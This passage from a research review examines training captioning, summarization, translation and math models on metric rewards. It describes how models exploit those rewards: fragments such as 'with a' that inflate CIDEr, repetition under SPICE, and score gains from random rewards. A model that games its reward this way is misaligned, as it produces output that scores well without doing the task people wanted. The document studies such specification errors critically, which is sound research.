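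Scoring sentences separately can also reward repetition, because two sentences may each match the reference well but contain much of the same information. In *Summary Level Training of Sentence Rewriting for Abstractive Summarization*, Bae, Kim and colleagues (2019) instead rewarded each choice by how much it changed the ROUGE-L score of the whole summary, much as Bahdanau and colleagues had done for each word of a translation. A sentence that repeats earlier information then adds little to the score or may even lower it. To estimate the possible benefit, they used the references to select sentences in two ways. Choosing sentences by their separate matches gave a ROUGE-1 score of 52.09, while repeatedly adding the sentence that most improved the whole summary gave 55.27. In actual training, the new reward raised ROUGE-1 by only 0.03 points, or 0.32 when the system also removed repetition.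 In a human evaluation with 20 articles, readability was about the same as for Chen and Bansal's system.

*Better Rewards Yield Better Summaries* (2019) also reported redundancy. For a sample of 20 articles, a system of this kind wrote six summaries with redundant sentences when trained with ROUGE-L as the reward, and two when trained with a reward learned from human judgments.

### Expert ratings of the repaired systems

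The evaluations of these repairs used different raters and questions, and most relied on crowd workers. *SummEval* (Fabbri, Kryściński and colleagues, 2020) later compared three of the systems under the same conditions. Three people who had written about summarization research rated summaries of 100 articles from 1 to 5 on qualities including coherence (how well the sentences fit together), consistency (whether the article supports the summary) and fluency (the quality of individual sentences).

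| System | ROUGE-L | Coherence | Consistency | Fluency | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First three sentences of the article | 36.1 | 4.16 | 4.98 | 4.94 | 4.14 |
| Pointer-generator | 36.0 | 3.29 | 4.65 | 4.79 | 3.55 |
| Pasunuru and Bansal | 36.8 | 3.44 | 4.82 | 4.86 | 3.83 |
| Kryściński and colleagues | 37.3 | 2.28 | 3.27 | 3.65 | 3.15 |
| Chen and Bansal | 38.1 | 2.38 | 4.67 | 4.50 | 3.52 |

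The system with saliency and entailment rewards did slightly better than the pointer-generator on every question. The system that chose sentences by reinforcement learning wrote fairly fluent, accurate sentences that fitted together poorly. Neither ROUGE nor the system's rewards, which were given separately for each sentence, would penalize this. The system with the novelty reward scored lowest in the study on all four questions. Its low consistency fits the concern that unsupported statements count as novel, but the system differed from the others in several ways, so the ratings do not isolate the reward's effect.

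Fabbri and colleagues also collected crd ratings of the same summaries and found almost no correlation with the experts' ratings. One accurate summary contained the words "camera camera camera". The experts gave it 5.0 for consistency and 1.7 for fluency, while the crowd workers gave it 3.2 and 2.8. The experts agreed partly because they could see one another's scores and revise their own in a second round. Still, the result casts doubt on small differences in the earlier crowd evaluations, including the apparent advantage of the mixed loss over cross-entropy. It casts less doubt on the large fall in readability after training on ROUGE alone, which is also evident from the fragments.

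Experts rated the simplest method in the table, copying the first three sentences of the article, above all three repaired systems on all four questions, although its ROUGE-L score was lower than theirs.

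## Image captions trained on CIDEr

Training on metric rewards succeeded most clearly in image captioning. Rennie and colleagues trained networks on CIDEr with the self-critical method and raised the best CIDEr score on the official COCO test server from 104.9 to 114.7. Luo notes that other researchers soon applied the method to video captions, reading comprehension and speech recognition. But some later systems produced many captions that broke off mid-phrase, and the broken endings raised their scores.

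### Gains on other metrics and in human ratings

Rennie and colleagues also trained the same network on different metrics and scored each version on all of them. Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score from 90.9, the result with cross-entropy training, to 106.3, and BLEU-4, ROUGE-L and METEOR rose too. METEOR was a much worse reward, lowering CIDEr to 80.5.

A gain on four metrics is better evidence than a gain on one, because a trick that raises one score may not raise the others. But all four metrics compare words with references, so they can share a weakness.

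Human ratings of video captions also favoured training on CIDEr. In *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, Pasunuru and Bansal (2017) combined the CIDEr reward with cross-entropy in a mixed loss, using a dataset of 10,000 short videos with 20 human captions each. CIDEr rose from 44.6 to 51.0. On a sample of 250 test captions, human judges found the CIDEr-trained system's caption more relevant to the video in 21.6 percent of cases and the cross-entropy system's in 13.6 percent. They saw no difference in the rest, and readability was about the same for both systems.

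The choice of metric mattered here too. When Pasunuru and Bansal used BLEU as the reward, BLEU scores rose, but people rated the captions lower than those from the cross-entropy system.

### Captions that end in "with a"

*Improving Reinforcement Learning Based Image Captioning with Natural Language Prior* (Guo, Chang and colleagues, 2018) found that networks trained on CIDEr often ended captions with fragments such as "with a", "on a" or "of a". One caption read "a tall building with a clock tower with a". These endings appeared in 46.4 percent of captions from the simpler network and 43.7 percent from a network with attention, which can focus on a different part of the image for each word. Neither network had written such endings after cross-entropy training.

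They then deleted the broken endings and scored the captions again. These are the results for the network with attention:

| Captions | CIDEr | BLEU-4 | ROUGE-L | METEOR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 95.1 | 29.2 | 52.8 | 24.8 |
| CIDEr training | 105.7 | 32.3 | 53.8 | 25.2 |
| CIDEr training, broken endings deleted | 100.8 | 30.8 | 53.1 | 24.1 |

Training on CIDEr raised the CIDEr score by 10.6 points, but deleting the fragments lowered it by 4.9, nearly half the gain. The fragments had also raised the other three scores, and without them METEOR was lower than after cross-entropy training. A rise on all four metrics therefore does not show that the captions improved.

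### Why a fragment raises the score

Suppose a person described the building as "a large brick building with a clock on a tower with a flag". This made-up reference has 13 words, while "a tall building with a clock tower" has seven. Adding "with a" to the caption changes its CIDEr-D score in two ways:

- **More matches.** The caption gains the words "with" and "a", the pairs "tower with" and "with a", and the three-word run "tower with a". All of them occur in the reference, and it contains "with a" twice, so clipping does not remove the second match.
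- **A smaller length penalty.** The difference in length falls from six words to four, which raises the length factor from 0.61 to 0.80. This alone increases the score by about a third.

If all word pairs had the same weight, their part of the score would rise from 0.26 to 0.47. The real gain would be smaller because CIDEr gives little weight to common pairs such as "with a".

The full phrase "with a flag" would score even higher, but the network would have to predict the right noun. If it wrote "with a balcony" instead, the unmatched noun, which has more weight than "with" or "a", would lower the cosine similarity. Ending the caption after "a" keeps the likely matches and avoids that risk.

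A fragment does not always raise the score. Against a seven-word reference, the same two words would make the caption too long and lower the length factor. This may be one reason why only about half the captions had broken endings.

If ending on a fragment gives a sampled caption a higher CIDEr score than the greedy caption, self-critical training reinforces the whole caption, including the fragment and the decision to stop after it.

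### The end token

A captioning network ends a caption by choosing an end token, which it treats as another word in its vocabulary. The program that computes the reward may count this token as a word or drop it. Rennie and colleagues reported in the supplement to their paper that counting it eliminated broken endings.

The end token has no weight in CIDEr as a single word because it occurs in every caption, but it affects the score as part of longer sequences of words. If some references end in "clock tower", a caption that stops there matches the pair "tower" and end token. Adding "with a" loses this match and creates a pair that human captions almost never contain, "a" followed by the end token.

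Hu, Cavicchioli and Capotondi (2023), in *A request for clarity over the End of Sequence token*, measured the effect. They trained four copies of a network from different random starts, and continued training each copy on CIDEr-D both with and without the end token. The table gives average scores on the test images:

| Reward during training | CIDEr-D | Captions with broken endings |
|---|---|---|
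| End token counted | 128.9 | none |
| End token not counted | 130.9 | 49.6% |
| End token not counted, fragments deleted before scoring | 127.3 | none |

Leaving out the token raised the score by 2.0 points. With the fragments deleted, the captions scored 1.6 points lower than captions from networks trained with the token, so the rest of the caption had also become slightly worse.

A program has to count the end-of-sequence token both when it calculates how rare each phrase is and when it scores a caption. Hu and colleagues found that captions had broken endings whenever the token was left out of either step.

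COCO's official scoring does not count the end token. A reward that also leaves it out matches the test more closely but produces worse captions than one that includes it. This is a counterexample to the 2015 argument that researchers should train a system on the same measure they use to test it.

### An error that raises the test score

It is not clear whether Guo and colleagues counted the end token, because their paper does not mention how the reward treats it. They built their system on Luo's public captioning code. Hu and colleagues found that a 2020 version of that code counts the token, but the experiments were done before that version. The rate of broken endings, 44 to 46 percent, is close to what Hu and colleagues saw when they left the token out, so the most likely explanation is that Guo and colleagues did not count it.

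In another captioning project, the choice depends on an option called use_eos in the reward code, in *utils.py* on GitHub. By default it is set to 0, and the function cuts off each caption just before the end token. Unless a researcher changes that setting, the reward does not account for how captions end.

Hu and colleagues looked for the code behind 25 captioning systems from 2018 to 2022. Twelve systems counted the token, eight did not, and the other five had no code that they could find. Leaving out the token can distort comparisons between systems. AoANet, a leading network of 2019, scored 127.6 when its training counted the token and 131.0 when it did not. X-Transformer, a leading network of 2020, scored 131.8 with the token counted. Most of the apparent progress between the two could have come from changing whether the token was counted.

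This was a specification error, meaning that the reward left out something its designers wanted, in this case complete sentences. The reward program discarded the only symbol that shows where a sentence stops. The CIDEr formula was unchanged, so nobody could find the mistake by reading it. The test score went up, so it didn't reveal the problem either. A few sample captions might also look fine, since about half of them end properly.

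Researchers who know about the problem can easily fix it by counting the token, but they then publish lower scores than competitors who don't. Hu and colleagues therefore released software that produces a short label for each system, stating how its reward treats the token, so readers can compare systems that treat it the same way.

### Limiting the choice of words

Guo and colleagues left the reward alone and restricted what the network could write during training:

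1. Their program collects all runs of four words that occur at least five times in the training captions.
2. At each step, the network may choose only a word that completes one of these runs. This cuts the average number of choices from more than 9,000 to 56.
3. The program samples ten captions for each update and trains on the one with the highest reward.

The broken endings disappeared, presumably because human captions almost never stop after "with a", which rules out the end token there. Training also took about half as long. With attention, the restricted network scored 102.0 on CIDEr, below the unrestricted network's 105.7 but above the 100.8 that the unrestricted network scored without its fragments.

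Ten volunteers then compared captions from the two attention networks on 200 images, with at least five judging each image. They preferred the restricted network 400 times and the unrestricted one 251 times, and called the captions about equal 349 times. The preference is clear but smaller than one might expect, given that over 40 percent of the unrestricted network's captions are broken. The volunteers saw those captions with their fragments, so the comparison does not show whether the restriction works better than deleting the endings.

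A fixed list of word runs also excludes good but rare phrases. In a second version, Guo and colleagues replaced the list with a small language model trained on the same captions, and banned only words to which it gave a very low probability. On their own test images, CIDEr rose to 105.9, slightly above the unrestricted network's score, and no captions had broken endings. On the official test server, the unrestricted network scored higher, 109.3 to 104.3, but 72.7 percent of its captions had broken endings.

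### Training on SPICE and SPIDEr

SPICE doesn't reward a bare "with a", but it allows the repetition described earlier. For a photograph of a fire truck, the network that Liu and colleagues trained on SPICE alone described a double-decker bus and continued "on a street with a bus on the street with a bus" until it reached the 30-word limit. Each new phrase was another chance to match an object or relation in the references. Pasunuru and Bansal also got long, repetitive captions when they used SPICE as a reward for video captioning.

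Training on SPIDEr, the sum of SPICE and CIDEr, largely removed the repetition. For the fire truck, the network wrote "a red fire truck is on a city street". Although the two metrics have equal weights, CIDEr probably influences training more. Captioning networks of the time scored around 1.0 on CIDEr and 0.2 on SPICE, so a given percentage improvement in CIDEr raises the sum much more than the same percentage improvement in SPICE.

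Liu and colleagues compared SPIDEr with a weighted mix of the standard COCO metrics, BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE. The mix won on every one of those metrics:

| Reward | CIDEr-D | METEOR | ROUGE-L | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (cross-entropy only) | 0.947 | 0.251 | 0.531 | 0.294 |
| Mix of COCO metrics | 1.013 | 0.257 | 0.550 | 0.332 |
| SPIDEr | 1.000 | 0.251 | 0.544 | 0.322 |

Human raters reversed the order of the two rewards. Three people graded each caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent, and the majority grade counted. The share of captions rated at least "okay" was 4 percentage points higher for SPIDEr than for the mix (p = 0.014). The raters also graded captions from both rewards, even the mix of standard metrics, above those from cross-entropy training.

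The definitions Liu and colleagues gave the raters cover only whether a caption describes the main objects and events correctly, specifically and completely, and don't mention grammar. The result is therefore good evidence that SPIDEr improved the content of captions, but weaker evidence about how well they read, although Liu and colleagues attributed the result to SPIDEr measuring both fluency and meaning.

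### Wrong captions with high scores

Pasunuru and Bansal collected captions that their network sampled during training and that were wrong but had high CIDEr scores. For a video of a man and a woman swimming in a pool, the network produced "a man and a whale are swimming in a pool". This scored 192.5, several times the average, because nearly all the words other than "whale" matched. "A panda is eating some fried" scored 256.8, although the reference said bamboo and the caption lacks its last word.

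Their remedy was CIDEnt, a reward that adds an entailment test to CIDEr. A classifier estimates the probability that each human caption for the video implies the generated one, and the program keeps the highest estimate. If it is below 0.33, the program subtracts a fixed penalty from the CIDEr score. The classifier gave the whale caption a probability of 0.02.

The penalty is roughly the average CIDEr score of the cross-entropy system. A wrong caption that scores more than twice that average, such as the whale caption, therefore still gets an above-average reward even after the penalty is subtracted.

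Judges preferred the captions trained on CIDEnt for relevance in 18.4 percent of cases, preferred those trained on plain CIDEr in 11.6 percent, and saw no difference in the rest. The CIDEr score also rose slightly, from 51.0 to 51.7, even though CIDEnt penalizes some high-scoring captions during training.

### Invented objects and repeated phrases

In captioning, hallucination means mentioning an object that is not in the image. Rohrbach and colleagues introduced the CHAIR measure of hallucination in 2018. It gives the share of captions with an invented object and the share of mentioned objects that are invented. Li and Chen used it in *Learning Compact Reward for Image Captioning* (2020) to compare cross-entropy with self-critical training in the same network. They tested on ordinary COCO images and on a harder selection in which objects appear in different combinations from those in the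 training images.

| Measure (percent, except SPICE) | Ordinary images, cross-entropy | Ordinary images, metric reward | Harder images, cross-entropy | Harder images, metric reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Captions with an invented object | 8.3 | 11.4 | 19.1 | 25.2 |
| Mentioned objects that are invented | 6.0 | 8.5 | 16.9 | 20.4 |
| Captions with a grammar error | 0.78 | 5.64 | 0.57 | 4.67 |
| Captions not in the training set | 49.7 | 88.5 | 58.8 | 87.3 |
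| Share of the references' vocabulary used | 12.4 | 11.4 | 12.5 | 12.7 |
| SPICE score | 19.0 | 20.7 | 18.6 | 18.1 |

The metric reward increased hallucination by about a third or more on most of these measures. On ordinary images, SPICE also rose, even though it compares objects. An invented object lowers SPICE's precision, but a caption can offset this by matching more of the references elsewhere. The paper names the reward as CIDEr in one place and SPICE in another, so it is unclear which metric caused the effect.

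Neither metric uses the image, so "on a table" is a good guess when tables often appear in the references for similar photographs. In one of Li and Chen's examples, a cat is sitting on a skateboard, but the network trained with the metric reward wrote "a cat sitting on top of a table with a".

That caption also has a broken ending, as do several of their other examples. Their grammar checker found errors in only about 5 percent of the captions, mostly misused articles, but it may have missed many fragments. Fragments also make diversity harder to judge, since a caption that ends in "with a" counts as new only because no person would have written it. The share of captions not found in the training set rose from 49.7 to 88.5 percent on ordinary images, but the network used a slightly smaller vocabulary. Li and Chen concluded that it was recombining frequent phrases such as "in a" and "of a".

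Workers also chose the best of five captions for each of 500 images from each selection. One caption came from the cross-entropy network, one from the network with the metric reward, and three from networks whose rewards were trained to distinguish human captions from generated ones. They chose the cross-entropy caption for 16.1 percent of ordinary images and the metric-trained one for 8.7 percent. On the harder images, the figures were 18.0 and 6.4 percent.

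These ratings conflict with those of Liu and colleagues and of Pasunuru and Bansal, who found that people preferred captions from networks trained on suitable metrics. Broken endings may explain much of the difference. The mixed loss for video captions discouraged such endings, and the sample captions Liu and colleagues published for SPIDEr are complete sentences.

### Captioning rewards since 2025

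Some recent work, such as Liang's 2025 experiment with GRPO, keeps CIDEr as the reward and changes only the algorithm.

*The Devil is in the EOS* (2025) instead tries to make captions more detailed by changing how training handles the end token. Because the human captions in the training data are short, cross-entropy training teaches a network to choose the end token too early. The method gradually reduces this bias by training on whole sampled captions, so the network writes longer descriptions.

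CIDEr-D would be a poor reward for that purpose when the references are short. A 30-word caption compared with a ten-word reference gets a length factor of 0.004, so it scores almost nothing even if every added detail is correct.

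## Whether the reward caused the gains in machine translation

In Google's 2016 translation system, reinforcement learning raised the English-French BLEU score from 40.35 to 41.16, but the average human rating went from 4.46 to 4.44. The raters scored translations of 500 sentences from 0 (nonsense) to 6 (perfect). They gave human translations an average of 4.82 and an older phrase-based system 3.87, so the test could detect large differences in quality.

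The reward was GLEU, the single-sentence substitute for BLEU, combined with some cross-entropy training. Google's researchers offered three possible reasons why the ratings did not rise:

- A sample of 500 sentences may be too small to reveal a slight improvement.
- People may not notice a gain of 0.81 BLEU points. Both systems combined eight networks, and the gain for single networks was a little larger, at 0.97.
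- BLEU may not match what readers perceive as quality.

The experiment could not show which of these explanations was correct. Because of this doubt, the researchers did not use reinforcement learning in their tests on Google's much larger production data.

The BLEU gain was not very robust either. For English-German, reinforcement learning added about 0.4 points on the development set but slightly lowered the test score, from 24.67 to 24.60. For English-French, part of the gain overlapped with the gain from better decoding. Google's decoder can correct for beam search's preference for short translations and penalize source words left untranslated. Reinforcement learning raised the development score from 30.3 to 32.0 without these corrections, but only from 31.4 to 32.2 with the best settings for each system.

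Given Google's ratings, a higher BLEU score may not have meant a better translation. Later experiments tested whether the BLEU reward had caused the higher score at all.

### A constant reward of 1

In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) tested whether the reward caused the gains. They trained a German-English system with cross-entropy and then with REINFORCE, using BLEU as the reward. To score each word, their program completed the sentence 20 times and averaged the BLEU scores. As a control, they repeated the training with a reward of 1 for everything the system wrote.

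| Training | BLEU |
|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 30.31 |
| REINFORCE with BLEU as reward | 30.73 |
| REINFORCE with a constant reward of 1 | 30.72 |

A reward that contained no information about quality produced almost the same gain as BLEU. Choshen and colleagues tried several other rewards, which all gave scores between 30.73 and 30.84, and found the improvement stable across trials.

They suspected that the gain came partly from peakiness, which is how much probability a model puts on its few most likely next words. They measured it by the probability of the top word, the total probability of the top ten, and entropy, which is lower when the probability is more concentrated. After training on BLEU, the system's average entropy fell from 3.45 to 2.82.

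It is less clear how peakiness would raise BLEU. Lowering the softmax temperature makes every distribution peakier but doesn't change how the words rank by probability, so greedy decoding still produces the same text. Beam search can produce a different text, because it compares the probabilities of whole sentences. Training can also reverse the ranking of two words that were almost equally probable. Choshen and colleagues relied on an earlier finding that lowering the temperature of language models brought gains similar to those of adversarial training, in which a second network supplies the reward, but they did not test a lower temperature on their own translation system.

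### Why a constant reward changes the model

In theory, a constant reward should produce no learning, because its average update is zero for the same reason that a baseline does not change the average gradient. But each single update still raises the probability of whatever the policy sampled.

Suppose the top word has a probability of 0.8 and the only alternative has 0.2. With a reward of 1, no baseline and a step size of 1, the possible updates are:

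| Sampled word | Chance | Change in the top word's raw number | New probability of the top word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top word | 0.8 | +0.2 | 0.86 |
| Alternative | 0.2 | −0.8 | 0.45 |

The average change in the raw number is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0, but four out of five updates make the distribution more peaked. The rare large steps balance the frequent small ones only over many samples, and a translation system usually samples at most a few times from the same context.

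A peaky distribution also tends to stay peaky. If the top word has a probability of 0.99, sampling it changes its logit by only 0.01. The alternative comes up once in a hundred samples, and even then the top word's probability falls only to 0.93.

Choshen and colleagues tested the effect of a constant reward by applying a single update to each of 10,000 next-word distributions from a trained translation system. The total probability of the ten most likely words rose far more often than it fell, and average entropy dropped from 2.9 to 2.85.

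Subtracting a baseline equal to the constant reward would make all these updates zero. In the translation experiment, subtracting a constant that brought the average reward to zero stopped the system from learning. This surprised Choshen and colleagues, because centring the reward normally speeds up REINFORCE. They took the result as a further sign that the BLEU reward had not caused the improvement.

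### Correct words that rarely rise

Their other argument was that REINFORCE is too slow to correct most errors, because a trained translation system mostly samples words that already have a high probability. With softmax, the slope of the expected reward for one word's raw number is

p × (r − J)

where p is the word's probability, r its reward and J the average reward. If a correct word earns 2 and the average is 1, the slope equals the word's probability. A correct word with a probability of 0.001 therefore rises 200 times more slowly at first than one with a probability of 0.2.

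Choshen and colleagues simulated the choice of a single word from a vocabulary of 30,715, starting from the probabilities of a real translation system. The correct word earned 2, the ten words that were most probable at the start earned 1, and all others earned 0. The outcome depended on the correct word's initial rank:

- **Second:** it became the most probable word.
- **Third or fourth:** it did not reach first place within 100,000 steps.
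- **Below fourth:** its probability hardly rose even after a million steps, roughly the number used in real training.

These simulations made learning easier in some ways, since the reward was free of noise and the learning rate was 0.1, about a thousand times the usual value in translation. They also made it harder by giving a positive reward to the wrong words that were already likely.

The real system put the correct word first in about two thirds of contexts. In about half of the remaining contexts, the correct word ranked fourth or lower, where the simulations predict little progress. Training on BLEU moved some correct words from second place to first but made no consistent change elsewhere in the top ten. Training on the constant reward produced a similar pattern.

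"Correct" here means the next word of one reference translation, so some of the words counted as errors may have been good alternatives.

### What minimum risk training optimizes

Minimum risk training, which computes the expected score within a small set of sampled translations, has a separate flaw. Choshen and colleagues proved with a three-outcome example that it does not, in general, maximize the expected reward. A single number θ, between 0 and 0.5, sets all the probabilities:

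| Outcome | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

The expected reward is θ + 0.5 × (1 − θ − 2θ²), which simplifies to 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ². It is highest at θ = 0.25. Raising θ further increases the probability of the good outcome, a, but increases the probability of the bad outcome, b, faster.

Now suppose the program samples two outcomes at a time and rescales their probabilities to add up to 1. If it draws the same outcome twice, there is nothing to compare and no update. The other three pairs have these effects at θ = 0.25:

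| Pair | Chance of drawing it | Slope within the pair | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 0.0625 | −0.889 | −0.056 |
| a and c | 0.3125 | +0.735 | +0.230 |
| b and c | 0.1563 | −0.778 | −0.122 |

The contributions add up to about +0.05, so the average update still raises θ at the point where it should stop, and training settles near 0.295 instead. The error arises because the method treats each pair as fixed. It calculates how θ affects the shares within the pair but does not account for a higher θ also making b more likely to appear in later samples.

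In this example the error lowers the expected reward only slightly, from 0.5625 at the optimum to 0.5605 at 0.295. Choshen and colleagues note that defining the parameter differently can put the two solutions arbitrarily far apart. Such an example shows that the method has no general guarantee, but it does not show that the method does badly in translation. Comparing the sampled outcomes with one another may even help, because words that the program did not sample no longer lose probability automatically. In the single-word simulations, minimum risk training increased peakiness only slightly, though it too was poor at promoting words that started in third place or below.

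### Training on a new domain

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, repeated the constant-reward test under more varied conditions. They objected that the earlier analysis had neglected two standard tools: a baseline that tracks the average reward and control over how widely the policy samples.

They used BLEU rewards to train two German-English systems on IWSLT14, a collection of translated talks. One system had already learned from the same collection with cross-entropy. The other had learned from WMT15, a different domain, so the talks were new to it. Both were tested on talks, using beam search with five candidates:

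| Training | BLEU, familiar domain | BLEU, new domain |
|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy only | 34.12 | 20.35 |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | 20.35 |
| Policy gradient | 34.24 | 22.62 |
| Policy gradient with average baseline | 34.40 | 24.53 |
| Policy gradient with baseline and temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | 24.86 |
| Minimum risk training | 34.68 | 27.08 |

In the new domain, BLEU rewards raised scores by up to 4.5 points with policy gradient and 6.7 with minimum risk training. The constant reward made the new-domain system worse at the usual learning rate and gained only 0.09 points on average at a tenth of that rate. The identical scores of 20.35 in the table suggest that the best version of the system came before this training.

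Yet the constant reward increased peakiness more than any other method in the new domain. The average probability of the top word rose by 115 percent, compared with 104 percent for minimum risk training. So greater peakiness alone did not improve the translations' BLEU scores.

Kiegeland and Kreutzer also showed that seeing German sentences from the new domain could not alone explain the gains. They trained the system on its own translations of those sentences without any reward. This also made its output distribution much peakier, but BLEU stayed at 20.35.

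The baseline, which had prevented learning in the earlier experiment, added almost 2 points in the new domain. In the familiar domain, baselines and higher temperatures also moved more reference words out of the lowest ranks, so the slow progress in the simulations is not a fixed limit on reinforcement learning.

Minimum risk training gave the best result in both domains, even though it is not guaranteed to maximize the expected reward. But it sampled five translations of each sentence while policy gradient sampled one, so the comparison does not show that its objective is better.

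### How much was left to learn

Kiegeland and Kreutzer attribute the conflict to how much the system still had to learn. In their familiar-domain test, even the best method gained only about half a point, because the system had already trained on the same sentences and references. Choshen and colleagues had likewise used WMT2015 data for both stages of training. With so little left to gain, a useful reward and a useless one may produce almost the same score. The difference becomes clear on new material, where the system makes more errors that the reward can detect.

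This explains the small effect of the BLEU reward in the 2019 experiment, but not the 0.41 points gained with a constant reward. In the comparable test by Kiegeland and Kreutzer, a constant reward gained 0.01 points. The two groups used different learning rates and training data, and neither experiment isolates the cause of the difference in gains.

The new-domain result is strong evidence that an informative reward can cause a gain in BLEU. It is weaker evidence that the translations improved, because BLEU was both the reward and the test, and Kiegeland and Kreutzer collected no human ratings. They aimed to simulate learning from feedback when no references are available. When references are available, training on them directly works better. Ordinary cross-entropy training on the references for the talks reached 29.38 BLEU, 2.3 points above minimum risk training.

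Human judges favoured minimum risk training in the experiments of Shen and colleagues and of Wang and Sennrich, but neither experiment included a constant-reward control, so these judgments also do not show whether the reward caused the gains.

### Random rewards for language models

Researchers later asked the same question about language models trained to solve mathematics problems. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, a program gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is correct and 0 otherwise. In *Spurious Rewards*, Shao, Li and colleagues (2025) replaced this check with rewards that were uninformative or wrong. They used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a mathematics model that scored 49.4 percent on MATH-500, a test of 500 problems, before this training.

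| What earned the reward | Gain on MATH-500 (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| The correct answer | 29.1 |
| The model's own most common answer before training | 27.1 |
| A particular wrong answer | 24.1 |
| Chance, with a probability of one half | 21.4 |
| Any answer in the requested box | 13.8 |

Random rewards produced nearly three quarters of the gain from correct ones. They serve here as the counterpart of the constant reward in translation. A constant reward would not change the model under GRPO, because GRPO subtracts the group's average reward and every advantage would be zero, whereas random rewards still vary within the group.

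The results did not carry over to Llama and OLMo models, which usually improved little or got worse with random or wrong rewards. Even for Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the correct reward had a clear advantage on AIME 2025, a competition held after the model's training data ended. The other rewards changed the score on that test by −0.4 to +4.5 points.

Shao and colleagues found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B often wrote Python code in its reasoning, although it could not run it. Before training, 65 percent of its responses contained code, and these were correct more often than the rest. After training on random rewards, the share rose to 95.6 percent. Making the model begin with "Let's solve this using Python" raised its score by 15 points without any training. Much of the gain from training could therefore come from the model writing code more often, which it could already do.

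Shao and colleagues attributed this shift to clipping, the part of GRPO that limits each update. Clipping removes the incentive to raise a word's probability beyond a fixed multiple of its old value. With a limit of 20 percent, a word with probability 0.02 reaches the limit at 0.024, while a word at 0.9 can rise to 1 without reaching it. Random rewards raise and lower words' probabilities equally often, but the limit holds back increases mainly for improbable words, which favours what the model already tends to write. When they turned clipping off, random rewards no longer gave a reliable gain, although individual runs sometimes improved by chance. In the 2026 revision of their paper, they state that gains from random rewards "do not reflect genuine capability improvements".

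### Memorized answers, strong models and chance

Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, argued that Qwen2.5-Math-7B had been trained on the test problems. When given the first 60 percent of each MATH-500 problem, it completed the rest word for word in 54.6 percent of cases, compared with 3.8 percent for Llama3.1-8B. On a test released after the Qwen model, both rates were zero. Random rewards might therefore help the model retrieve memorized answers. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) proposes the same explanation and tries to identify the layers responsible in Qwen models.

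Wu and colleagues generated new arithmetic problems to remove the effect of memorization. On these problems, correct rewards steadily improved the model, random rewards made training unstable and produced no reliable gain, and rewarding wrong answers quickly damaged the model.

The starting score was also misleadingly low. Qwen's base models do worse when the prompt uses the official chat format, and Wu and colleagues found that much of the apparent gain only brought the model up to its score without that format. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu found similar discrepancies when they compared scores from several reinforcement learning papers, including *Spurious Rewards*, with official or standardized results. They argue that training should at least improve scores more than a better prompt does.

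In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) disputed that clipping or memorization fully explains why random rewards improve models. They calculated that the bias from clipping is too small to act as a learning signal. Clipping mainly lowers entropy, much as training in translation increases peakiness, and they found that lower entropy does not by itself improve performance. They also reported gains from random rewards in Llama and QwQ models. They argue that a strong model writes few wrong answers, so random rewards have fewer chances to reinforce errors.

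The strength of the model's answers cannot be the whole explanation either, according to an experiment by Mao, Yu and colleagues (2026) in *Probe with Participation Trophies*. They trained two copies of the same OLMo model, saved at different points in its original training, on identical answers with identical random rewards. When the answers came from the earlier copy, the later copy gained 4.5 percentage points on average and the earlier one gained 0.6. When the answers came from the later copy, the later copy gained 13.7 points and the earlier one gained 2.9. Since the answers and rewards were the same for both copies, the difference in their gains must come from the copies themselves.

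Mao and colleagues also compared correct and random rewards at many stages of OLMo's training, using newly generated arithmetic problems:

| Copy of the model | Starting accuracy | Average gain, correct rewards | Average gain, random rewards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in pretraining | near zero | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| End of pretraining | 2.5% | 79.5 | 4.3 |
| Shortly after the switch to more selective data | 13.5% | large | 26.8 |

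At the end of pretraining, the information in the reward accounted for nearly all of the improvement. Shortly afterwards, the model could improve a great deal without it. Across twelve copies from this later stage, the average effect of random rewards ranged from a loss of 11.8 points to a gain of 26.8, and exceeded 10 points for only three copies. The largest average gain came from four of eight runs, which reached between 59.0 and 77.5 percent.

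These gains on new problems are evidence against memorization as the only cause. They also conflict less than they first appear to with the unstable results of Wu and colleagues, since a few lucky runs can produce a high average. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review, describes the cause as unresolved because the experiments differ in prompts, clipping and models.

The conference version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends testing new training methods on several model families and including random or otherwise uninformative rewards as a control. The results for OLMo suggest that this control needs many runs, because a single run with random rewards can look like a success or a failure by chance.

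## Dialogue agents trained on handcrafted rewards and simulated users

A good reply in a conversation may share no words with the reference, unlike a good translation, which usually shares at least some. If someone asks "Why don't we go see a movie?", a friend might answer "Nah, I hate that stuff, let's do something active" or "Oh sure! Heard the film about Turing is out!" Both answers are reasonable, but if one is the reference, the other gets a BLEU score of 0. Dialogue researchers therefore mostly looked for other rewards. Some wrote formulas for the qualities of a good conversation, and others rewarded a system for completing a task with a simulated user.

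### Word overlap in conversation

The film example comes from Liu, Lowe and colleagues (2016), in *How NOT To Evaluate Your Dialogue System*, who tested whether metrics agree with people about replies. They took 20 conversations from Twitter and 20 from a collection of technical support chats about the Ubuntu operating system. For each conversation they gathered five replies: one that a person wrote, one picked at random from elsewhere in the data, and three from dialogue systems. Volunteers rated how appropriate each reply was on a scale from 1 to 5. These are the rank correlations between the scores and the ratings:

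| Metric | Twitter | Ubuntu |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU-2 | 0.36 | 0.04 |
| BLEU-4 | 0.34 | 0.12 |
| METEOR | 0.19 | 0.06 |
| ROUGE-L | 0.12 | 0.05 |
| Average of word vectors | 0.23 | −0.14 |
| One half of the raters against the other | 0.95 | 0.96 |

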